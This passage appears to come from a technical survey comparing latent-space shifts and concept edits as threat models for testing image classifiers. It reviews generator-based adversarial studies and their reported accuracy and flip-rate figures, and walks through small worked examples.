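Lin and colleagues trained two classifiers on latent shifts, one using a one-step search for harmful shifts and the other a five-step search. The one-step classifier was more accurate on unchanged images (80.77% against 78.10%) but less accurate under latent attack (20.19% against 27.53%). This is evidence against treating accuracy and latent robustness as the same thing. It is consistent with the experiment by Stutz and colleagues, who varied the amount of data and didn't claim that the two go together across different training methods.

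If latent examples are ordinary mistakes, training on them should improve ordinary accuracy. The results are mixed:

- Stutz and colleagues found a clear benefit on the letters, especially with little training data, but it had almost gone on clothing, where the generators were worse.
- Lin and colleagues raised accuracy on reconstructed photographs from 74.72% to 78.10%.
- Xiao and colleagues saw accuracy on CIFAR-10 fall from 91.80% to 78.93%.

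Stutz and colleagues suggest that the generator's quality may explain the difference, but so could a latent budget large enough to change labels.

#### Which kind of change does more damage?

Xiao and colleagues disagree with the view that adversarial examples are mainly an off-manifold problem, partly because their latent attacks on CIFAR-10 fooled networks more often than pixel attacks did. But the two attacks had different budgets. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) notes that at equal pixel distance, an attacker who can choose any image does at least as well as one restricted to the manifold, because both can use every on-manifold image. So a latent attack can beat the best pixel attack only by moving the image a greater pixel distance.

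Xiao and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which both kinds of change had the same L2 budget. They found the directions in which CIFAR-10 images of a class vary most and least, then restricted a pixel attack to one set or the other. The attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 12% when restricted to the 500 directions of greatest variation, to 22% with the 500 of least variation, and to about 5% with no restriction. The directions of greatest variation were somewhat more harmful, but both sets did serious damage. For a hardened network, with 1,000 directions in each set, the two accuracies were 58.74% and 66.43%, but the paper's text assigns them to the two sets in the order that contradicts its own conclusion. The comparison is also limited because flat directions only roughly approximate the curved surface on which natural images are assumed to lie.

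### Searching without a starting image

Song and colleagues used no starting image. Their generator takes a class and a latent code, so they could request a 7 and search for a code whose image the classifier under test would misclassify. The search began at a random code and penalised moving far from it, mainly to keep the results varied. A second penalty applied when a separate classifier, trained along with the generator, no longer assigned the image to the requested class. The search had no fixed limit on how far the code could move, so this threat model is looser than a bounded latent shift.

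Without an original image, the researchers had no label to reuse, so they needed the five workers per picture described earlier. The workers could also reject a picture as belonging to no class. On ordinary MNIST digits, 99.6% of their majority votes matched the official labels, so their judgements were a good stand-in for the oracle.

The study mainly reports the share of misclassified pictures that people assigned to the requested class. This share was 86.6% for a second classifier with a mathematical guarantee against pixel changes and 88.8% for the one already mentioned. When the requested digit was a 1, it fell to 48.3% for one classifier and 57.3% for the other. A generator's class setting is therefore not a reliable oracle label, even for simple digits.

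Classifiers hardened by training on pixel attacks did no better. The figure was 85.2% for a hardened MNIST network, 84.2% for one that classifies house numbers and 91.1% for one that classifies celebrity faces by gender. A pixel attack had succeeded on only 10.4% of images against the same MNIST network, but that rate is not comparable with the 85.2% because the search again kept only misclassified pictures. The study shows that a search can find many valid errors, but not how common they are near a typical latent code.

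Song and colleagues tested other classifiers on the valid images made to attack the hardened MNIST network. An undefended network of the same design got 95.1% right, and the two classifiers with guarantees got 77.1% and 84.3%. Most of the errors were therefore specific to the network under attack, so the images were not simply hard to read. This result also fits poorly with the idea that on-manifold examples are just difficult cases from the data, because similar networks should also misclassify difficult cases.

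The pictures still looked somewhat artificial. When people saw one next to a real digit, they identified the artificial one 76.8% of the time for one guaranteed classifier and 78.2% for the other, where guessing would give 50%. Pixel attacks large enough to fool the classifiers about as often were easier to spot, and people identified them 92.9% and 87.6% of the time. The first two figures reflect both the generator's usual flaws and any that the search added.

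### Controlling which part of the code changes

Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, criticise this approach because small steps in the latent space can change the picture a lot or make it unrealistic. They used StyleGAN, which has style variables for a picture's larger features and noise variables for fine detail such as texture. In a generator of bedrooms, the style variables at the top layers control the camera's viewpoint, those at the middle layers control the furniture, and those at the bottom layers control colours and materials.

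A tester can change only some of these variables to roughly limit how the image changes. But a shift in the style variables could still recolour a scene or add or remove objects, and the tester doesn't specify which. A concept edit instead changes a property that the tester specifies.

Poursaeed and colleagues had three workers label each of 4,800 altered pictures of scenes, cars and cats. The majority vote matched the intended class for 99.7% of pictures with altered noise and 98.7% of those with altered style. People also judged 74.7% of unaltered StyleGAN pictures to be real, compared with 74.3% of those with altered noise and 70.8% of those with altered style. Most of the artificial look therefore came from the generator, and very little from the attack.

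The attack stopped as soon as the classifier made a mistake, usually after fewer than ten steps, so these rates apply to fairly short shifts. The label check did not cover the study's face images, where it would have mattered most. To fool a gender classifier, the attack removed men's beards and made some women's faces more masculine. These changes move an image towards the other class for people as well as the classifier.

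The researchers also tested an ImageNet classifier with a guarantee against small L2 changes. Its accuracy fell from 63.1% on clean pictures to 37.8% after noise changes and 21.7% after style changes. The guarantee still holds because the attack had no pixel limit, although the researchers describe the defence as broken. They acknowledge that the strength of such attacks is difficult to compare fairly without a common budget.

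### Does training against pixel attacks help?

Two later studies trained matched networks against pixel attacks, latent attacks, both or neither, then tested each network against both kinds of attack. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures below come from Xiao and colleagues, and the figures for the ten ImageNet classes come from Lin and colleagues. The pixel attacks had L∞ budgets of 0.3 on MNIST, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on the ImageNet classes.

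| Images | Training against | Accuracy, unchanged | Accuracy, pixel attack | Accuracy, latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Neither | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST | Pixel attacks | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| MNIST | Latent attacks | 98.63% | 2.11% | 96.78% |
| MNIST | Both | 98.45% | 95.70% | 96.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | Neither | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixel attacks | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
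| CIFAR-10 | Latent attacks | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 79.21% | 49.77% | 28.54% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | Neither | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | Pixel attacks | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | Latent attacks | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | Both | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

Training against pixel attacks raised accuracy under latent attacks by only five to seven percentage points. All three datasets have ten classes, so random guessing would score about 10%. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the networks trained against pixel attacks scored below that under latent attack. Training against latent attacks was no better at protecting against pixel attacks. Xiao and colleagues also report ImageNet results, but nearly all their figures are identical to those of Lin and colleagues, so they are not an independent replication.

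The toy generator shows one possible reason why so little carries over. Suppose training makes a classifier stable against all L2 pixel changes of up to 0.3. In the direction where the generator multiplies a step by 10, this covers latent steps of up to 0.03. In the other direction, it covers steps of up to 3. A latent attacker with a budget of 0.3 can therefore take a step ten times larger than the training covered by choosing the first direction. Xiao and colleagues add a mathematical analysis of artificial data with a known manifold, in which pixel training concentrates on off-manifold directions and neglects on-manifold ones.

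Training on both kinds of attack gave reasonable protection against each, and against some changes that neither covers. Lin and colleagues tested their networks on artificial fog placed to cause errors. On the original photographs, the network trained only on pixel attacks kept 23.28% accuracy, and the one trained on both kept 36.25%.

Lin and colleagues report no human check of the labels after a latent shift, so some of the apparent errors may be correct responses to changed content. Both studies also tested only networks from 2022 or earlier, so they don't show whether the much stronger ones that now lead RobustBench transfer better.

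### Latent shifts with diffusion models

Recent work mostly uses diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. The starting noise serves as the latent code. To begin from a photograph, a tester has to invert the process to find noise from which the model would reproduce the photograph.

*SCA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) inverts a photograph with essentially no reconstruction error. At each step, the model predicts a slightly cleaner image, and the method records what the prediction missed as a noise map. Adding these maps back reproduces the photograph. This removes the problem that Lin and colleagues had with StyleGAN, but even when the reconstruction at z is exact, the images at nearby codes may not be faithful to the photograph.

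Pan and colleagues show that earlier diffusion attacks can change what an image depicts. In one example, a photograph shows a woman sitting in a sled and a man standing beside her, and the attack removes the woman. They argue, in line with the Jacobian example, that small latent changes can alter an image greatly and that limiting the norm of those changes does little to control the image's meaning. Their own method keeps the noise maps fixed and guides the process with a detailed caption from a language model that can interpret images. In their main illustration, only the writing on a coffee cup and the pattern in the coffee change.

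The paper's formal threat model limits the "semantic distance" between the original and the altered image, but its algorithm limits only the size of the latent step. The caption and the noise maps make the content more likely to survive but don't guarantee it, so someone still has to check the label.

*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) changes a different code, the compressed version of the image that many diffusion models work on. A separate network, called an autoencoder, produces this version and later decodes it. The attack skips the diffusion steps. According to the paper, changing the compressed version favours smooth changes over connected regions and produces images that also fool classifiers other than the one under attack. But the autoencoder only compresses and decompresses images. The diffusion model has learned which compressed images are plausible, so there is less reason to think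 that changes made without it are on-manifold.

*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (May 2026) does more to keep the correct answer fixed. It tests systems that draw a map of the road from a car's cameras. Its method, MIRAGE, inverts real driving images and searches nearby codes for scenes that make the predicted map worse. The diffusion model also receives the road layout as an input, which is meant to keep the lanes and edges in place and so keep the correct map the same. The search also uses a model that compares images with text to favour plausible changes in the road surface, such as shadows and texture. The tester therefore decides in advance what kind of change is acceptable, but the search determines which shadow appears and where.

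## What is a concept edit, and how does it differ from a latent shift?

In a concept edit, the tester names the exact change instead of leaving it to a search like MIRAGE's.

The tester first fixes a vocabulary of K yes-or-no concepts and describes an image by a string c of K ones and zeros, with a one for each concept that is present. An edit replaces c with another string c̃. A budget of τ allows every edit for which

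#{i : c̃ᵢ ≠ cᵢ} ≤ τ.

The left side is the Hamming distance between the two strings.

Zhang and colleagues use K = 15 for the CUB birds, choosing the concepts by how often they occur. With a budget of 2, a tester can switch any of 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 pairs of concepts, switch any one of the 15 concepts, or change nothing, which gives 121 descriptions. The tester could generate and check an image for each one. But with all 112 CUB concepts, there are 6,216 pairs and about 134 million ways to switch exactly five concepts.

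Zhang and colleagues switch exactly τ concepts at random, so their budget of 2 is narrower than the definition above: it covers the 105 pairs but not the single switches. Leaving out single switches can matter because a second switch may undo the effect of the first on a classifier's prediction.

A string of 15 ones and zeros leaves out most of what is in a picture, so thousands of photographs could share the same string. Editing the string therefore doesn't determine a new image. A further step has to produce a picture that fits the edited string and otherwise resembles the original.

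### Switching a concept inside a generator

In *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a tool that does this, called a concept bottleneck autoencoder, which Zhang and colleagues use in their tests. It sits in the middle of a pretrained generator whose weights stay frozen. The first part of the generator, g₁, turns the latent code z into intermediate numbers w, and the second part, g₂, turns w into a picture. The autoencoder's encoder, E, turns w into a concept vector, and its decoder, D, turns a concept vector back into numbers that g₂ can use.

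An edit takes four steps.

1. The tester draws a code z and computes w = g₁(z).
2. The encoder computes the concept vector E(w). Each yes-or-no concept has a pair of scores, one for "present" and one for "absent", and the higher score gives the concept's state. The vector also contains 40 numbers without names, which carry information about the rest of the picture.
3. The tester swaps the two scores of the chosen concept. If "smiling" has the scores (2.1, −0.4), they become (−0.4, 2.1). Everything else in the vector stays the same.
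4. The decoder turns the edited vector into new intermediate numbers, and g₂ turns those into a picture.

Swapping keeps the scores within their usual range, and the tester doesn't have to decide how far to push them.

Training the decoder to respond sensibly to a swap is the difficult part, because there are no pairs of generated faces that differ only in a smile. Kulkarni and colleagues use a separate classifier to label the concepts in generated pictures. The encoder learns to match these labels, and the whole autoencoder learns to reproduce both w and the picture. During training, a program also swaps a random concept, generates the new picture and labels it with the same classifier. The training penalises the autoencoder unless the chosen concept has changed and the other listed concepts have not. The training does not check unlisted properties directly, although some of the 40 unnamed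 numbers encode them. One turned out to correspond to sunglasses and another to earrings.

The autoencoder alters pictures even without an edit. Kulkarni and colleagues measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower when generated images are more like real ones. For StyleGAN2 faces, inserting the autoencoder raised the distance from 7.66 to 9.52, and swaps raised it only to 9.65. A fair test therefore compares an edited picture with the autoencoder's unedited version rather than the generator's original output. Zhang and colleagues define their generator with the autoencoder already in place, so their latent shifts and concept edits share the same baseline.

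Instead of swapping scores, Kulkarni and colleagues also made edits by searching for a small change to w that would make the encoder output the desired concepts. Each number in w could change by at most 0.1. This method carries out a concept edit through a bounded latent shift, applied in the middle of the generator instead of at its input. Raising the limit made the edits succeed more often but lowered image quality. The search doesn't use the decoder, so the researchers also trained an encoder by itself, which they call a concept controller.

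### How often does the intended concept change?

Kulkarni and colleagues treated the presence and the absence of a concept as separate targets. For each target, they took 5,000 codes whose images did not match it, made the edit, and used a classifier trained on real photographs to check whether the edited images did. The face datasets, CelebA and its higher-resolution version CelebA-HQ, had eight concepts each, and the bird data had ten. The table gives the share of successful edits.

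| Images | Generator | Swapping scores | Search with the autoencoder's encoder | Search with the concept controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 64 × 64 | Basic GAN | 47.34% | 61.14% | 51.14% |
| CelebA, 64 × 64 | Progressive GAN | 40.31% | 41.73% | 58.94% |
| CelebA, 64 × 64 | Diffusion | 23.72% | 38.09% | 41.45% |
| CelebA-HQ, 256 × 256 | Diffusion | 23.50% | 50.49% | 56.70% |
| CelebA-HQ, 256 × 256 | StyleGAN2 | 40.27% | 61.66% | 67.95% |
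| CelebA-HQ, 256 × 256 | Progressive GAN | 29.31% | 32.10% | 47.29% |
| CUB, 64 × 64 | Diffusion | 25.64% | 36.94% | 44.47% |
| CUB, 64 × 64 | Basic GAN | 20.89% | 46.03% | 48.91% |
| CUB, 256 × 256 | StyleGAN2 | 10.52% | 65.11% | 44.72% |

These rates clearly improve on earlier work for faces. A previous design, which trains the whole generator around the concepts, reached 25.60% on CelebA with a basic GAN. On the small CUB pictures it reached 21.30%, about the same rate as swapping scores.

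The rates are still low in absolute terms, though. Every figure for swapping is below the 50% that a tester would average by ignoring the original picture and drawing an unrelated one from the same generator. If 60% of the generator's faces smile, for example, the new face would meet the target "smiling" 60% of the time and the target "not smiling" 40% of the time, which averages to 50%. The average would be the same for any other proportion of smiles. An edit is therefore useful only if it keeps the rest of the picture, which the success rate does not measure.

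The lowest rate in the table, 10.52%, is for the setting closest to Zhang and colleagues' bird experiments, which also swap scores in a StyleGAN trained on CUB. Their rate may differ because they trained their own autoencoder with a different set of concepts. But they count changes in the concept vector, not in the picture, so their concept flip rate for a swap of five concepts is exactly five. Their budget is a number of swaps, some of which may have no visible effect.

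A swap can fail because the encoder scored the concept wrongly before the edit. For the StyleGAN2 birds, the encoder agreed with the separate classifier on 81.33% of concepts, so on average about two of the ten concepts in a picture start with their scores in the wrong order. Swapping such a pair pushes the concept towards the state it already has.

Success also depends on the concept and on the labels used in training. When people looked at about a hundred StyleGAN2 faces per concept after a swap, they saw the requested smile in 77.27% of them, but saw a woman in only 17.73% of the faces that were supposed to become female. The automatic classifier gave roughly similar rates of 65.90% and 17.02%. Training with labels from CLIP, a general model that matches images with text, requires only the concept names, but it cut the success rate for these faces from 40.27% to 20.61%.

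#### What else changes?

Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that an edit meant to add a smile may also change the hair colour, and that their success rate does not measure such changes. Judging by eye, they found that the search usually disturbed other concepts less than swapping did, but they don't give a figure for this.

Molecules are easier to check than photographs because a program can determine exactly which structures a molecule contains. *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (Balaji, Kumar and Varshney, 2026) therefore measures both intended and unintended changes. Its concepts are structural features, such as a ring of four atoms, and chemically impossible molecules count as failed edits. In a test with ten concepts, the paper's generator added a requested feature 31.98% of the time, and average accuracy on the other concepts, which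 were supposed to stay the same, was 54.77%. A simpler generator, which receives the desired concepts as an extra input, had a success rate of 16.12% and an accuracy of 78.24% on the other concepts. Ranking the two by success rate alone would hide that the more successful generator was worse at preserving the other concepts.

Balaji and colleagues also point out that switching one concept alone can result in a combination of concepts that never occurs in the data. They therefore tried steering towards the nearest description, by Hamming distance, that included the target and matched a training molecule. With 35 concepts, this raised the success rate from 17.83% to 31.51% for adding a feature and from 27.26% to 49.23% for removing one.

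Faces have the same problem. Kulkarni and colleagues' eight face concepts include "smiling", "mouth open" and "high cheekbones", which often change together when someone smiles. Switching only "smiling" may produce an odd face, while an ordinary smile may change all three and use up a budget of three. A tester could allow only combinations found in real photographs, but some pictures might then have no permitted edit under a budget of one.

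### Three things called concept-level attacks

The phrase "concept-level attack" can refer to three quite different operations. The red-winged bird shows how they differ.

A concept edit changes the picture itself, for example by giving a bird a blue wing. The tester may make this edit by changing a concept vector in the generator, but the result is a new picture that the tester can give to any classifier and any person can inspect.

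In the second, the wing stays red, but the attacker adds faint noise to the pixels so that a concept-prediction model predicts a blue wing. Zhang and colleagues cite 2023 work by Sanchit Sinha and others, who found that predicted concepts can be fragile in this way. This is an ordinary pixel perturbation, except that it targets the predicted concepts. The oracle label and the correct description of the wing stay the same.

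In the third, someone leaves the picture unchanged and overwrites the value for "red wing" inside the classifier, after it computes its concepts and before it derives the class from them. This is only possible in a classifier with a concept layer, such as a concept bottleneck model. An expert can legitimately use the same access to correct a concept that the model got wrong. An attacker can also tamper with concepts during training, so that a hidden trigger later causes errors the attacker chose.

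Only the first of these operations is a concept edit in the sense used here. The other two matter for the security of classifiers that base their predictions on concepts, but they don't test how a classifier responds when the content of a picture changes.

### An attack that keeps the concept fixed

A fourth use of "concept" describes almost the reverse of a concept edit. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from the one that studied the CUB birds, uses the word for the identity of a particular object, such as one long-eared corgi. The attack keeps that identity and varies the pose, viewpoint and background until a classifier assigns the picture to a class the attacker has chosen.

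They describe the attack as drawing pictures from a probability distribution,

p_adv(x) ∝ p_vic(x) · p_dis(x).

The first factor, p_vic, is high for pictures that the classifier under attack assigns to the target class y. It is proportional to p(y | x)ᶜ, where p(y | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to y for picture x, and the constant c controls the weight of this factor. The second factor, p_dis, is high for pictures that show the right object. A picture is likely under the product only if both factors are reasonably large.

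An ordinary pixel attack fits the same formula. If p_dis is proportional to exp(−‖x − x₀‖²), it is a bell curve centred on one photograph x₀, so images become less likely as their L2 distance from x₀ grows. GenAI Hub's *Hub researchers use concept-based attack to stress test AI safety* describes the pixel attack as the special case where the concept is a single image. The bell curve does not match a strict budget exactly, because it makes large changes unlikely without forbidding them. A strict budget would need a p_dis that is constant up to a distance ε from x₀ and zero beyond it.

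A broader p_dis helps the attacker, as an example with invented numbers shows. The target class is "coffee mug" and c is 1. A normal portrait of the corgi has a weight of 0.9 under p_dis, but the classifier gives "coffee mug" a probability of only 0.001, so the product is 0.0009. A badly distorted picture, in which the dog has turned into something like a mug, has a weight of 0.001 and a mug probability of 0.9, so the product is the same. If these are the only options, the attack either fails or ruins the picture of the dog. If p_dis also covers the corgi curled up in a round basket, with a weight of 0.1 and a mug probability of 0.3, the product for that picture is 0.03. This is more than thirty times either of the others, so the attack will nearly always produce the basket picture.

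A theorem and an experiment support this idea, but they don't quite match because they take the Kullback–Leibler divergence in opposite orders. This divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another, and its value depends on the order of the two. The theorem assumes that p_dis is Gaussian and shows that widening it lowers the divergence from p_vic to p_dis, up to a point. The experiment estimates the divergence from p_dis to p_vic. For all 26 objects tested, the average divergence was lower for the broad distribution than for the single-image one, although for four objects the spread across target classes was larger than the average difference.

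#### Results

The 26 objects included pets, toys and household items, each with five or six photographs. For each object, Zhang, Ding and colleagues used an image generator and prompts written by a language model to make 30 pictures in more varied settings. They then fine-tuned a diffusion model on these pictures to serve as p_dis. Pairing each object with 30 target classes from ImageNet gave 780 attacks on ResNet-50, a standard network. For each attack, they generated ten pictures and kept the best.

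The network assigned 97.82% of the chosen pictures to the target class, compared with 59.23% when the same method used a p_dis built around a single photograph. The gap was larger when the researchers drew only one picture per attack: 81.41% compared with 26.03%. DiffAttack, an earlier method that searches the latent space of a diffusion model from one photograph, reached 84.23%.

Five annotators also judged whether each picture showed the same item as the original. When several of the ten pictures fooled the network, the researchers kept either the one with the lowest probability for the target class (the conservative rule) or the one with the highest (the aggressive rule). The annotators accepted 96.54% of the conservative choices and 88.08% of the aggressive ones, compared with 80.41% for the single-photograph version and 75.77% for DiffAttack.

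The aggressive choices were better at fooling other networks, though only by a lenient standard. Very few pictures from any method made a second network rank the target class first, so the researchers counted a success whenever the target ranked in the top 100 of the 1,000 classes, which would happen 10% of the time in a random ranking. On eight other networks, success rates were 25.64% to 63.21% for pictures made with the aggressive choices and 20.00% to 47.69% for DiffAttack's pictures.

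An edit can preserve an object's identity and still change the image's oracle label. The target classes included "coffee mug", "pillow", "laptop" and "pizza", and the attack could change the background. If it put the corgi on a pillow, a classifier that answered "pillow" would be naming something in the picture, but the annotators could still correctly say that it was the same dog. One of the objects was also a border collie, and "collie" was a target class. The study therefore shows that the attack can preserve an object's identity very well, but it doesn't establish how many of the classifier's answers were plainly wrong.

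This threat model has no budget like ε or τ. The permitted changes depend on the pictures used to fine-tune p_dis, so a tester who wants to hold the background fixed has to leave varied backgrounds out of that set. The threat model also excludes many concept edits. The annotators had instructions to reject a picture if a clear colour difference affected recognition of the item, so repainting a wing from red to blue could count as a failed attack. Turning the bird round would be allowed, although in a concept edit that is an unwanted side effect.

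### Two budgets side by side

| | Latent shift | Concept edit |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of the budget | Length of the step in the latent code | Number of concepts switched |
| Continuity | Continuous, with steps as small as the tester likes | Discrete, with at least one whole concept switched |
| Usual search method | Following gradients, or random sampling | Trying every edit if there are few, otherwise sampling or a guided search |
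| Reading a failure | People compare two pictures and work out what changed | The edit names the change, provided that nothing else changed |
| Need for a vocabulary | None, but the generator limits what can vary | Complete, since the tester can't switch an unlisted concept |
| Who could make the change | Someone who can submit generated pictures | Someone who can alter the scene or edit its picture |

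A latent budget depends on how the generator scales its code, and a concept budget depends on which concepts someone chose to list, so neither is a neutral measure of how much a picture changes. Repainting a wing takes one switch if the vocabulary lists "red wing" as one concept, but two if it lists the upper and lower wing separately. A budget of 2 out of 15 concepts may also allow a larger visible change than a budget of 2 out of 112, because each concept in a smaller, broader vocabulary covers more of the picture. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report both kinds of budget in their CUB study but don't treat a given ε as equivalent to a given τ.

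The main advantage of a concept edit is that a developer can describe the change that caused a failure. If a classifier changes its answer when a bird's bill turns black, the developer can look for other birds with black bills and collect more training pictures of them. When a latent shift causes a failure, the developer has a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers and two pictures that may differ in many small ways. But the description of a concept edit is reliable only if the edit made the intended change. If the bill stayed yellow and the background changed instead, the developer would look for the wrong fault.

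The advantage of a latent shift over a concept edit is that it can change features nobody thought to list. The ten bird concepts that Kulkarni and colleagues used cover size, shape, pattern and the colour of a few parts. They don't include lighting, viewpoint, blur or whether a branch covers half the bird, all of which could affect a classifier.

An attacker can make some concept edits without a generator, for example by putting on sunglasses or shaving off a beard before facing a camera. Other edits make little sense as attacks. Bird size is one of the ten CUB concepts, but nobody can turn a large bird into a small one. Software that edits photographs from written instructions widens the range of edits. A latent shift is harder to carry out in the physical world because it usually mixes many changes at once, so an attacker would have to submit the generated picture. Both threat models are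 therefore easier to justify as tests of varied content than as descriptions of a likely attack.

### A generator with three numbers

The two threat models allow different changes, as a small invented example shows. Suppose a generator produces an image of a bird from the latent code z = (0.1, 2, p), where p sets the bird's pose. The bird has a red wing (concept A) if the first number is positive and a white belly (concept B) if the second is, so it starts with both.

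With a latent budget of 0.3, a step of −0.2 can change the first number from 0.1 to −0.1, so the wing is no longer red. Removing the white belly would take a step of at least 2, which exceeds the budget. If the other two numbers stay the same, the pose can change by up to 0.3 in either direction. After a step of −0.2 in the first number, the pose can still change by up to √(0.3² − 0.2²), or about 0.22.

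With a budget of one concept, a tester can switch either A or B. Switching the belly uses no more of the budget than switching the wing, although the belly is twenty times further from its threshold in the latent code. The pose isn't in the vocabulary, so the tester can't request a change to it, and an ideal edit leaves it at p.

Each threat model therefore allows a change that the other rules out. The bird at (0.1, 2, p + 0.3), which has turned slightly, is within the latent budget, but no concept edit produces it. The bird at (0.1, −2, p), which has lost its white belly, is one concept edit away but far outside the latent budget. Only the change to the wing is possible under both threat models.

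Larger budgets don't make the two match. A latent budget of 2.1 is enough to change the belly, but it also allows much larger changes of pose and lets the wing and belly change together, since that takes a step only slightly larger than √(0.1² + 2²), or about 2.0025. A budget of two concepts also lets the wing and belly change together, but still allows no change of pose. Adding a concept such as "facing left" would let the tester turn the bird round, but not turn it slightly without changing which way it faces.

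A classifier can pass either test and fail the other. One that identifies the species from the belly alone never changes its answer within the latent budget of 0.3, but it does when the tester switches B. Another might ignore both colours and change its answer once the pose passes p + 0.2. It withstands every ideal concept edit, even with a budget of two, but fails the latent test because a slight turn of the bird changes its answer.

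## How can one experiment test latent shifts and concept edits separately?

In a September 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues tested the same two classifiers on latent shifts and, separately, on concept edits. They wanted to settle a disagreement about concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts first and then derive the class from those concepts alone. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-Based Models* (Sinha et al., 2023) argued that small perturbations can disturb the predicted concepts, while *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness* (Rasheed et al., 2024) found that such models withstand some attacks better than ordinary networks. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the two papers measured different things.

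### One generator and two places to change it

Zhang and colleagues use a frozen generator that contains the concept autoencoder by Kulkarni and colleagues, and they give both classifiers the same pictures from it. For a latent shift, they add random noise to the latent code z and make no other change. For a concept edit, they leave z unchanged and swap the "present" and "absent" scores of τ randomly chosen concepts before the decoder runs.

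The generator for the CUB birds is a StyleGAN with 15 concepts. The other dataset, RIVAL-10, has about 26,000 photographs in ten broad classes such as trucks, ships and dogs, annotated for 18 visual attributes. Its generator is BigGAN, another generative adversarial network.

The standard classifier is a ResNet-50. The concept bottleneck model uses the same pretrained network as its backbone and adds a concept layer after it. For each concept, this layer has a direction in the space of the backbone's internal features, and the concept's score depends on how far an image's features lie along that direction. A final layer predicts the class from these scores. Because both classifiers use the same backbone, a difference between them should come from the concept layer and the final layer.

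The experiment therefore involves two concept vectors. The generator's vector helps determine what the picture shows, and the concept bottleneck model predicts its own vector from the finished picture. A swap changes the generator's vector directly and affects the bottleneck model's vector only through the picture.

#### Pictures on which both classifiers agree

A generated picture of a bird has no official species label. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep only the generated pictures that both classifiers label the same way, and use that shared label as the reference. Both classifiers then start with 100% accuracy by definition.

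This rule gives the classifiers a common starting point, but it probably makes both look more stable than they would on all generated pictures. It discards pictures on which the classifiers disagree, and at least one classifier is often close to changing its prediction on those pictures.

The rule also doesn't make the classifiers equally confident. Suppose both classify a bird as a cardinal, but the standard classifier gives that species a probability of 90% and the concept bottleneck model gives it 40%, with 35% for the next species. The picture passes the rule, but a much smaller change could flip the concept bottleneck model's prediction. The shared label may also be wrong, and an edit may change the correct answer, so a flipped prediction shows instability but not necessarily an error.

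#### Three measures

Besides the prediction flip rate, the experiment measures the concept flip rate, which is the average number of the generator's concepts that change state. Small classifiers read each state from the generator's concept vector, so every swap counts even if it has no visible effect. (The paper's formula divides by the number of concepts, but its tables give counts.)

The remaining measure, decision function sensitivity, applies only to the concept bottleneck model. It is the average distance that the model's own concept vector moves. If r(x) is that vector for a picture x, and x̃ is the altered picture, the distance is

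‖r(x) − r(x̃)‖₂.

For example, if three scores go from (1.2, −0.5, 0.3) to (0.8, −0.5, 0.6), the differences are −0.4, 0 and 0.3, and the distance is 0.5. All three scores keep their sign, so the vector has moved without any concept switching.

### What random changes did

The table gives the averages over five random sets of 200 pictures. "Movement" is the decision function sensitivity.

| Change | CUB: concepts changed | CUB: standard classifier flips | CUB: concept bottleneck model flips | CUB: movement | RIVAL-10: concepts changed | RIVAL-10: standard classifier flips |
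|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent, ε = 0.05 | 0.40 | 27.1% | 31.4% | 1.28 | 0.32 | 0.00% |
| Latent, ε = 0.1 | 0.79 | 42.2% | 46.6% | 1.59 | 0.67 | 0.00% |
| Latent, ε = 0.3 | 2.14 | 74.6% | 76.6% | 3.26 | 2.11 | 0.00% |
| Latent, ε = 0.5 | 3.15 | 86.3% | 87.8% | 4.08 | 4.09 | 0.00% |
| Latent, ε = 0.8 | 4.10 | 92.6% | 93.2% | 4.84 | 8.36 | 0.02% |
| 1 swap | 1 | 42.7% | 45.0% | 1.87 | 1 | 0.00% |
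| 2 swaps | 2 | 58.4% | 60.9% | 2.57 | 2 | 0.07% |
| 5 swaps | 5 | 77.7% | 80.1% | 3.61 | 5 | 0.72% |
| 10 swaps | 10 | 90.0% | 90.4% | 4.46 | 10 | 6.22% |

On the birds, both classifiers change their answers very often. The concept bottleneck model does so more often at every budget, but by at most 4.4 percentage points. On RIVAL-10, the two classifiers' rates differ by at most 0.1 points at every budget, and almost no answers change until ten of the 18 concepts have been swapped.

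Zhang and colleagues attribute the stability on RIVAL-10 to its classes, which are much easier to tell apart than 200 bird species. The generator may also contribute, because BigGAN normally receives the class as an input separate from the latent code. If the experiment used it that way, a latent shift could change a truck's pose or lighting, but the class input would still be "truck".

### Comparing changes at equal concept flip rates

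Because ε and τ have different units, the concept flip rate is a rough way to match latent shifts with swaps. On the birds, a latent budget of 0.5 changes 3.15 concepts on average and flips 86.3% of the standard classifier's predictions. Five swaps change more concepts but flip only 77.7% of its predictions.

Interpolating between rows of the table gives a closer match. When two concepts change, latent shifts flip about 71% of the standard classifier's predictions and swaps flip 58%. When four change, latent shifts flip about 92% and swaps about 71%. When only one changes, the difference is only about five percentage points.

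This suggests that a latent shift changes more in a bird picture than the listed concepts. It might change the pose or the background, or make a red wing paler without removing the red. Zhang and colleagues suggest that latent shifts do more than direct swaps to distort the features a classifier relies on, perhaps because the mapping from code to concepts to picture is so nonlinear.

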